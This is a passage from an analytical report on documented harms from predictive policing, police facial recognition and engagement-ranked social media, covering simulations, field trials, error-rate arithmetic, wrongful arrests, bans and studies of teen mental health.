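| Between races, patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between races, average share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality between neighbourhoods grew more than twice as fast under PredPol as under the one-year map. The comparison with the one-month map is less clear, because inequality grew faster under PredPol on some measures and faster under the one-month map on others. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing could become worse than hot-spot policing in the long run. This is plausible, but they simulated only 300 days.

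The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol was trained on. When it was trained on aggravated assaults, its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it was trained on all crimes, they drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the places it over-policed most often were mainly White areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most of the simulations.

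Over-policing here means getting a larger share of patrols than of crime. The simulation treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so if past policing had missed more crime in White neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would be less over-policed than they appear. The simulation also left out any deterrent effect of patrols. It is good evidence that older methods have feedback loops too, and that a forecaster shouldn't assume the Oakland pattern will hold in every city.

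### Trials in the field

PredPol's software did well in a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. On each of 510 days, the software and a human analyst each marked boxes on a map to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) found that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, gives the 7.4% as the reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol. In separate accuracy tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did.

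Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two who had co-founded it. Random assignment limits how much this conflict of interest can distort the results, but an independent replication would be more convincing. A later analysis, partly by the same researchers, found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between software days and analyst days. It didn't examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time, and the trial was poorly suited to detecting that because crimes found on both kinds of day went into the same records.

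Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model from records such as past property crimes and juvenile arrests. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), an independent study for the research organisation RAND, compared three districts that used the model with three that didn't and found no significant reduction in property crime. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because it covered only six districts and the police didn't always carry out the planned patrols.

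Good field evidence is scarce. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviews 161 studies of place-based forecasting, only six of which tested a system in real police work. Three of the six checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. Five of the six reported some benefit, as did nearly all the tests on historical data, which makes publication bias likely. The review left out tools that use crime data alone, so it doesn't cover PredPol's own trial.

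*Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024) reports that The Markup later checked about 23,600 predictions that the same company, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Any forecast for one small box during one shift will usually fail, however. In one Los Angeles division, where the software did about twice as well as the analyst, 46 crimes fell inside up to 4,680 boxes, or about one per hundred, which is more than double Plainfield's rate. Judging whether the software was useless in Plainfield would also require knowing how much crime the town had and how well an analyst would have done there.

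### Chicago's list

The best evidence on person-based forecasts comes from a pilot of Chicago's list. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on it and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood compared these people with others who had similar risk scores and arrest histories but weren't on the list.

Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. The study can't show whether those arrests were justified. People on the list also had somewhat higher risk scores than the comparison group, and the statistical adjustment may not have completely removed that difference.

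The police had few instructions for helping anyone. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. A model that is fairly good at identifying people in danger might still do harm if the only available response is more police contact. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that programmes combining warnings with offers of social services have a better record, and that most evaluations found they reduced violence.

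### Bans, withdrawals and what replaced the products

Los Angeles shut down LASER, which scored individuals, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Its police inspector general had found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. Chicago ended its list in 2019, after it had grown to more than 400,000 people. The city's inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had never led to a conviction. In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing.

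The clearest record of harm to individuals comes from Pasco County, Florida. Beginning in 2011, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to flag likely future offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said they were ordered to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued. In 2024 the office agreed to pay them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and permanently ended the programme.

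Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. Thomas points out that the ban does not cover the place-based tools that many European police forces use. The Act also exempts national security.

SoundThinking, a company known for detecting gunshots, took over Geolitica's customers and now includes prediction in a larger set of police products. The law professor Elizabeth Joh said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that prediction was becoming one part of an automated system that also draws on licence-plate readers, video and social media.

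PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* describes a US Border Patrol algorithm that flags vehicles by their routes. Local police then stop the drivers, often citing a minor offence such as tinted windows. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and have police stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

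A product's disappearance counts as the end of a harm only if the practice also stops, as it did in Pasco County, at least for that programme. Elsewhere, the harm would be classed as receding if measured by PredPol's customers, but it couldn't be classified by the number of people affected by police forecasts, because no public figures for exposure seem to exist. Complaints could fall even as the practice spreads, because a driver stopped as a result of a forecast can't report it if the police mention only a tinted window. Arrests that resulted from old forecasts may also stay in police databases, where later models can learn from them. A survey limited to products still on sale would miss PredPol.

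### Where the feedback loop carries over to AI

The urn model fits any AI system that decides where people look, learns only from what they find there and treats those findings as a fair sample. The welfare office that checks only flagged claims meets all three conditions if it retrains its software on the fraud it finds. A hiring model that learns only from the people it recommended nearly meets them. Lending fits less well because a borrower's credit file also includes loans from other lenders, which, like residents' calls to the police, provide information from outside the system's own decisions.

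In the urn model, an officer who chose a neighbourhood at random each day would eventually learn both crime rates correctly. A welfare office could likewise investigate a random sample of claims, including ones that look innocent. Knowing whether a system includes random checks is probably more useful for forecasting a runaway loop than knowing how closely it resembles PredPol.

Legal checks may be weaker than the Pasco settlement suggests. American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and Joh expects courts to accept predictions as one factor in meeting that flexible standard. People rejected by a private company's hiring model may not know that a prediction was involved, which would make it hard for them to sue.

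Research on predictive policing describes a well-understood feedback mechanism but provides no base rate for the harm. Nobody appears to have counted wrongful stops per forecast in a working system, and the evidence for feedback comes mostly from mathematics and simulation. A forecaster can reasonably expect uncorrected systems of this kind to become less accurate about the places or people they neglect, but how fast they decline and which group this hurts most will depend on the data.

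### Dates and victims

The first official warning came in November 2009, when Laurie Robinson, a senior Justice Department official, asked attendees at the first national symposium on predictive policing how police could avoid infringing on privacy and civil liberties.

| Milestone | Forecasts of places | Forecasts of people |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2009 | 2009 |
| Wide use | From about 2013 | By 2016, when more than 280,000 people in Chicago had notable scores |
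| First measurement | 2016, in the Oakland simulation | 2016, in RAND's study of Chicago |
| First binding remedy | 2020, in Santa Cruz only | 2020 in Santa Cruz, 2025 across the EU |

Legal remedies came at least 11 years after the first warning, and the earliest covered only one city. Los Angeles and Chicago withdrew their programmes sooner, though no law required them to.

The documented victims are mostly people police singled out by name, such as McDaniel and the families in Pasco County. Place-based tools probably did the most harm to residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods, which in many American cities are disproportionately Black and Latino. That harm is harder to document, because someone stopped on a street corner cannot know whether the officer was there because of a software prediction.

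## Facial recognition and biometric surveillance

A false face match is easier to trace than a police patrol guided by a software forecast, because the match puts one person's name into an investigation and a lawyer may later find it in the case file. Government laboratories have tested facial recognition for more than two decades, so the record includes measured error rates as well as named victims. These tests measure how often the software confuses two faces, but nobody has measured how often these errors lead police to arrest the wrong person.

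### Searching millions of faces

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares that list with the list for another photograph to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

Phones use one-to-one matching, which checks a face against a stored image of the owner. Police use one-to-many matching. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes this as checking a face against a list of known faces for possible matches. In a retrospective search, the face comes from an existing image, such as a still from a security camera. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people's faces as they walk past and compare them with a watchlist.

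A very low error rate can still produce many false matches when the list is long:

expected false matches per search = size of database × chance of a false match per comparison

British police search a database of about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. Suppose facial recognition software confuses two different people once in 10 million comparisons. At that rate, a stranger would almost never unlock someone else's phone, but a police search would return 1.9 innocent people on average, and about 85% of searches would return at least one.

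Suppose police run 1,000 such searches, the culprit is in the database in half of them, and the software finds 99% of the culprits who are there. It would return 495 culprits and about 1,900 innocent people, so about one in five of the people returned would be the culprit. Of the 500 searches where the culprit isn't in the database, about 425 would return only innocent people.

The error rate in this example is invented, but the size of the database and the 99% come from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm that British police use. The example assumes that every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match. In practice, false matches are more common among people who look alike, so the risk depends on who is in the database and how well the software tells members of each group apart.

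### Accuracy tests by demographic group

Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of them from the FBI, found in 2012 that six facial recognition algorithms were less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, brought the issue to wide public attention. It tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified the sex of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products misclassified as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released versions with much smaller gaps. The study's error rates don't apply to police searches, which use facial recognition to identify people rather than classify their sex.

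In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one matching, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. In searches of American police photographs, Black women had the highest rate of false matches, though a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

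In NIST's later tests, the leading algorithms rarely miss a true match in a good photograph, whatever the person's race or sex. False match rates still differ between groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false match rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times its rate for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The ratio compares two extreme groups, and both rates may be tiny. If the lower rate were one in 10 million, the higher would be about one in 28,000. A search of millions of photographs could then return many false matches, though the rate would hardly matter for unlocking a phone.

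Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police algorithm for the Home Office, the interior ministry. In its summary, the ministry said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". But according to the laboratory's full report, at one of the settings tested, a search for someone who wasn't in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

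Police could have reduced the gap by raising the threshold. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered this and then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

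The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. The best current software can therefore treat groups almost equally, if police choose those settings and keep them even when they want more leads.

### The known wrongful arrests

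The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for limits on facial recognition, counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Most of them are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers who list the first 14 by name. Unequal error rates probably contributed, but Black Americans are also overrepresented in police photograph databases, which would produce a racial gap even if the software were equally accurate for every race.

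Robert Dillon, the man in the announcement's title, is a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy security footage through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up.

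The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police applied for an arrest warrant without mentioning the poor quality of the image, physical differences between Dillon and the suspect, or a search of licence-plate records that suggested Dillon's vehicles had been nowhere near the scene. A restaurant employee had also described the suspect as a "regular". Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

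### How a false match contaminates a line-up

A photo line-up is supposed to test a witness's memory. Police place the suspect's photograph among photographs of "fillers", people known to be innocent. A witness with an accurate memory who has never seen the suspect should have no reason to choose that photograph over the others.

Facial recognition makes a police line-up unreliable because the software has already searched a huge database for the person who looks most like the culprit. If that person is innocent, the line-up contains one close lookalike and several fillers who resemble the culprit less, and an honest witness may well pick the lookalike. Police then seem to have two independent pieces of evidence, but the software match and the witness's choice both rest on the same resemblance.

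Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases the only check was an officer's own comparison of two photographs. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, although she lived in Oklahoma and her social media posts placed her there. The detectives thought she looked like the woman in the footage, as one would expect of someone found by a search for similar faces.

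More accurate software may not solve this problem. It should produce fewer false matches, but the innocent people it returns will tend to look more like the culprit, so witnesses and detectives may find those errors harder to spot.

Other evidence could often have cleared the suspect. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Many police departments already had rules that a match was only a lead, so the rules alone did not protect these people.

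### An inspection and a court ruling

British police have the same rule, but in November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, the police watchdog for England and Wales, reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". The quotation comes from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

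Inspectors found that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred images or images containing several faces. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches, which makes it hard to establish later why someone became a suspect.

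In the same month, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors had dropped the case after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from lawsuits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

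The ruling may help few other victims, because police can usually point to some other evidence, even if the match led them to it. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 10 hours. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that another federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer in 2025 because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

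Detroit's rules now go further than the Kentucky ruling. A settlement with Robert Williams, another man Detroit police wrongly arrested, bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law.

### Why 15 cases give no rate

Estimating the risk of wrongful arrest per search requires the number of wrongful arrests and the number of searches, and neither is known for the United States. If police had run 20 million searches and all the wrongful arrests had come to light, the rate would be about one in 1.3 million. If they had run 2 million and only a tenth of the wrongful arrests had come to light, it would be about one in 13,000. Without a national count of searches, nobody can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

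The count of 15 is certainly too low. Osorio was arrested in 2024, but he isn't among the 14 people Yu and Wessler name, and Kentucky isn't among the ten states where the ACLU knew of cases in June 2026. Other victims may never learn that software identified them. The ACLU of Ohio reports that when Cleveland police applied to search a murder suspect's home, they didn't tell the judge that they were relying on a face search or that it had returned several people. The suspect may or may not be guilty, but courts can't question a match they don't know about.

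The dates of the known arrests are also a poor guide to the trend. The 14 named cases are spread fairly evenly, at about two a year from 2019 to 2025, but more cases from recent years will probably emerge. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest, for example, was added to the list only in 2026.

Britain publishes the number of searches but not the number of errors. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage is consistent with very different levels of accuracy. If the culprit was in the database in three-quarters of the searches, nearly every list of results could have included the right person. If the culprit was in the database in only half of them, nearly a quarter of all searches returned only innocent people. The National Physical Laboratory's results support the first explanation, if they hold for the whole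 database and for blurred images.

Western Australia's police have published both figures for a five-month trial of live facial recognition.

| Use | Exposure | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| US police searches, 2019 to mid-2026 | Unknown | 15 wrongful arrests |
| UK retrospective searches, year to March 2026 | 291,341 searches | Unknown |
| Western Australian live trial, five months | 1,380,882 faces | 9 incorrect alerts |

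The Australian figures work out at one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces. That is a valid base rate for passers-by, but for someone the system has just flagged, the relevant rate is the share of alerts that were incorrect. The trial led to 122 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most 9 in 131 alerts, or about 7%, were incorrect. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

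London's Metropolitan Police reported an even lower rate for a pilot in Croydon, with one false alert in almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force hadn't released the full evaluation.

Neither rate for live facial recognition can be used to estimate the missing rate for retrospective searches. Live systems compare faces with a watchlist, which is much shorter than a national database of custody photographs, so each face has fewer chances of a false match. An officer can also question the person on the spot, whereas Kimberlee Williams learned of the warrants only when guards at a military base detained her. Dillon was able to deny the crime, but his lawyers allege that police left his denial out of the warrant application.

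### Harm from accurate systems

Facial recognition can cause harm even when it identifies people correctly. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities use it at checkpoints and on cameras to track Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch examined a police app from the region in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it was part of a system that flagged people for investigation over behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. Police sent some of those people to detention camps, and more accurate cameras would have made the system more dangerous for them.

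Protesters face a similar risk. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist, and police apparently used facial recognition to find him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

Democracies have also taken photographs for one purpose and used them for another. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report by the Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology, found that the FBI could request searches of driver's licence photographs in many American states, including 18.4 million in Kentucky. Most of the people in these photographs had never been suspected of a crime.

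In Britain, the High Court ruled in 2012 that the Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully by keeping custody photographs of people who were never convicted. A year later, the national police database gained a facial recognition search. Computer Weekly reports that a recent official review found the database still held hundreds of thousands of unlawfully kept photographs, and that a former biometrics commissioner had put the number at "probably several million". People whose photographs the police should have deleted can therefore still turn up as false matches.

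Facial recognition is now spreading to police officers' phones. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* describes a pilot in Merseyside of 125 phones that let officers check the identity of people they meet. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers scanned this way in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population. This doesn't prove discrimination, since the people officers meet may differ from the population as a whole. But making the technology equally accurate for every ethnic group would not remove the gap, because officers decide whom to scan.

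William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics in England and Wales. He expects facial recognition to reach drones and body-worn cameras too. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he argues that live use conflicts directly with the rights to privacy and peaceful assembly. Critics and police can therefore disagree about the harm even if they agree on every error rate. On his view, the harm in Western Australia includes the scanning of more than a million people who had done nothing to attract police attention, as well as the nine incorrect alerts.

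### Better accuracy and wider use

Newer algorithms make fewer errors per comparison, which should lower harm per exposure, but exposure has grown. *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (Biometric Update) reports that British police ran just over 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024. The latest annual figure is about a sixth higher than that. Live use has grown much faster. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) describes a consultancy's count of 613 live deployments in England and Wales since 2015, 463 of them in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025.

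No country appears to have counted wrongful arrests from facial recognition over time, so we don't know whether better accuracy has reduced them more than wider use has increased them, and we can't classify the trajectory of this harm. The trajectory is clearer for surveillance, because better accuracy doesn't reduce the harm to someone whom police track for protesting, and it makes wider use more attractive.

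Facial recognition is also hard to compare with older ways of identifying suspects. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to a majority of the early American convictions that DNA evidence overturned, so police were arresting the wrong people long before they had this software. A face search may sometimes prevent such a mistake by finding the real culprit, but it also lets police consider millions of people with no connection to the crime, whom a detective would otherwise never have investigated.

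Like a facial recognition search of a large database, any AI system that looks for a few wrongdoers among many innocent people can flag many of the innocent even if its error rate is low. If a welfare office screened a million honest claims and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would have 1,000 innocent people to investigate. Developers often offer human review as a safeguard, but it is probably a weak one for these systems too. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first and has only the same evidence adds little. Forecasters should give more weight to review that draws on evidence the software didn't use, such as an alibi.

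Other AI systems could be more harmful than face searches because their errors may be harder to disprove. A suspect can sometimes disprove a false match, as Osorio did by showing that he wasn't at the bank, but a benefits claimant whom software flags for unusual spending may have no single fact that would clear them. On the other hand, a stopped benefit is usually easier to reverse than six months in jail, so even a reliable estimate of the rate of wrongful arrest would be little help in judging the severity of other automated decisions. Face searches have even less in common with chatbots, whose harms mostly don't depend on identifying anyone.

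### Dates and victims

| Milestone | Searches for suspects | Live surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| First prominent warning | 2012, in a US Senate hearing | 2001, after police scanned the Super Bowl crowd in Tampa, Florida |
| Wide use | By 2016 in the United States | From about 2017 in Xinjiang, 2024 in England and Wales |
| First measurement | 2002 for differences in accuracy by sex and age, in a US government test; none for wrongful arrests | Police counts of false alerts, none for effects on protest |
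| First binding remedy | 2019, in San Francisco only | 2019, in San Francisco only |

In May 2019, San Francisco lawmakers acted on warnings about facial recognition and banned police and other city agencies from using it. The first wrongful arrest involving the technology became public a year later. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have followed, but most of the country has no such ban.

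In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Police later resumed using it, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were doing so by March 2026, according to POST, the British parliament's research office. The European Union has banned most live use by police since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the British government promised a dedicated law and a new watchdog, but parliament has not yet passed the law.

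Most people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match are Black, and some lost jobs or homes while they waited for prosecutors to drop the charges. In Britain, Black women had the highest measured risk of a false match, but nobody has published a count of the people police arrested as a result. Uyghurs have suffered the worst documented harm from biometric surveillance, and the system would have harmed them even if it had identified every face correctly.

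## Social media

The harms that people attribute to social media are usually harder to trace than a wrongful arrest, which has a victim, a date and a police force that made the decision. A teenager who becomes depressed after two years on Instagram might have become depressed anyway, and nobody decided that it should happen. Researchers therefore have to estimate how users would have fared without the product. They have done this with experiments on tens of thousands of people, which provide better evidence on harm from mass use than any other past case offers.

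Critics have blamed social media for depression, political hatred, false news, harassment, the sexual exploitation of children and ethnic violence. Researchers have studied its effects on adolescent mental health the most. The most serious accusation is that it contributed to ethnic violence in Myanmar, where the army drove out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017.

### Ranking for engagement

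Most platforms don't show posts in the order people wrote them. Software predicts how a user will react to each available post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. In simplified form:

score = chance of a like × value of a like + chance of a comment × value of a comment + ...

The company chooses how many points each type of engagement is worth. Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook's 2018 formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. A post's score is the sum of the chance of each type of engagement multiplied by its points. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. An attack on a politician might have a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry emoji and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 +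 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.85. The attack ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it. Facebook cut the value of the angry emoji to zero in 2020.

The formula has no term for whether the user is better off. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed showed users more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked.

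Other features are designed to increase growth in the same way. Facebook's "People You May Know" suggests new contacts. Coda Story reports that it showed Dragana Kaurin, who fled Sarajevo as a child, the profile of a former teacher rumoured to have shot at civilians in the war. The feature has also shown women their stalkers' profiles.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this as a natural experiment. They matched the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health, and calculated:

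effect = change in mental health at colleges that gained Facebook − change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same

The subtraction removes fixed differences between colleges and any trend that affected all students alike. The result could still be wrong if something else changed at the same colleges when Facebook arrived, so the study also compared students at the same college who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

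An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. Among a million students, 20,000 more would be depressed, so a small average effect adds up to a large total when many people are exposed.

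The harm was greatest for students whose age, sex and other fixed traits already put them at risk. It grew the longer students were on the platform, for up to two and a half years. Students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority also suffered more. Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was that students compared their own social lives unfavourably with other people's.

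Facebook had no news feed for most of this period. The best evidence that social media harms young people's mental health therefore comes mostly from a version without engagement ranking, so a forecaster can't cite it as proof that ranking causes the harm.

### Paying people to stop

In other experiments, researchers have paid people to stop using social media. In one, a team including Allcott, Braghieri and Eichmeyer paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations).

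The newest and largest of these experiments took place before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. Afterwards participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

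| Platform | Improvement in standard deviations | Statistical strength | Group that seemed to drive the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 | Significant, even after correcting for the many outcomes tested | People over 35 |
| Instagram | 0.041 | Significant alone, but not after that correction | Women under 25 |

Leaving Facebook improved emotional state less than a quarter as much as the average psychological intervention, which improves it by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants replaced all of their Instagram time and most of their Facebook time with other apps, so the experiment mostly compared using these platforms with using other apps, rather than with being offline.

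Employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the outside academics were unpaid and controlled the analysis and text. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the three questions aren't clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to think the true effect is much larger or smaller.

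### The argument over teenagers

American teenagers' mental health began to worsen around 2012, and by 2019 clinical-level depression had doubled, according to psychologist Jean Twenge's Senate testimony, *The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops* (2026). Social media became part of adolescence over roughly the same years. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline it caused.

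Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, used surveys of 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States. They ran thousands of defensible analyses of the data rather than choosing one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that such links may also run the other way, because young people who are already struggling use social media more. Some sceptics add that adults have often raised false alarms about new media.

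The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, Twenge and others replied that Orben and Przybylski's averages combined television with social media and boys with girls, which would hide a larger effect of social media on girls. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) gave seven lines of evidence that the harm is large enough to show up in national trends. They also argue that trials reporting no benefit from cutting back on social media often combine several outcomes, and that depression improves when analysed by itself.

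New data have not ended the dispute. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on a large Manchester study under a headline saying that time on social media doesn't increase teenagers' mental health problems. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* argued that public discussion had exaggerated the study's findings and neglected risks in how the products work.

The most useful reply to the sceptics is that trials usually study adults who quit social media for a few weeks while everyone around them keeps using it (Felton 2026, *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*). But the theory that social media damaged a generation is about children who join young, stay for years and grow up among friends who do the same. Most American and British adolescents join before they are 13.

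Social media could affect a whole school much more than it affects each user individually. As an invented example, suppose that once most pupils at a school use it, everyone's mood falls by 0.30 standard deviations, including that of pupils who stay off it, because friends stop meeting in person. Pupils who use it themselves lose another 0.05. A trial that paid a few pupils to quit would measure the 0.05 benefit of quitting but not the 0.30 decline shared by the whole school.

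Felton doesn't claim that the hidden effect is this large, and accepts that economic troubles may have hurt teenagers too. The college study offers a partial check, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once and the estimate includes effects on students who didn't join. That estimate, 0.085, was within the range of about 0.04 to 0.09 found by paying individuals to quit. But the study covered older students, a simpler product and at most a few years. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions they describe as relatively strong.

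Forecasters can be fairly confident that giving up social media for a few weeks has a small effect on adults, but nobody has measured the effect of growing up with it well enough to give a rate.

### Experiments on the 2020 election

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), from the same research partnership with Meta, found that deactivation had little or no effect on people's political views, their opinion of the other party or their belief in claims of election fraud. Deactivation did reduce political participation, mainly online.

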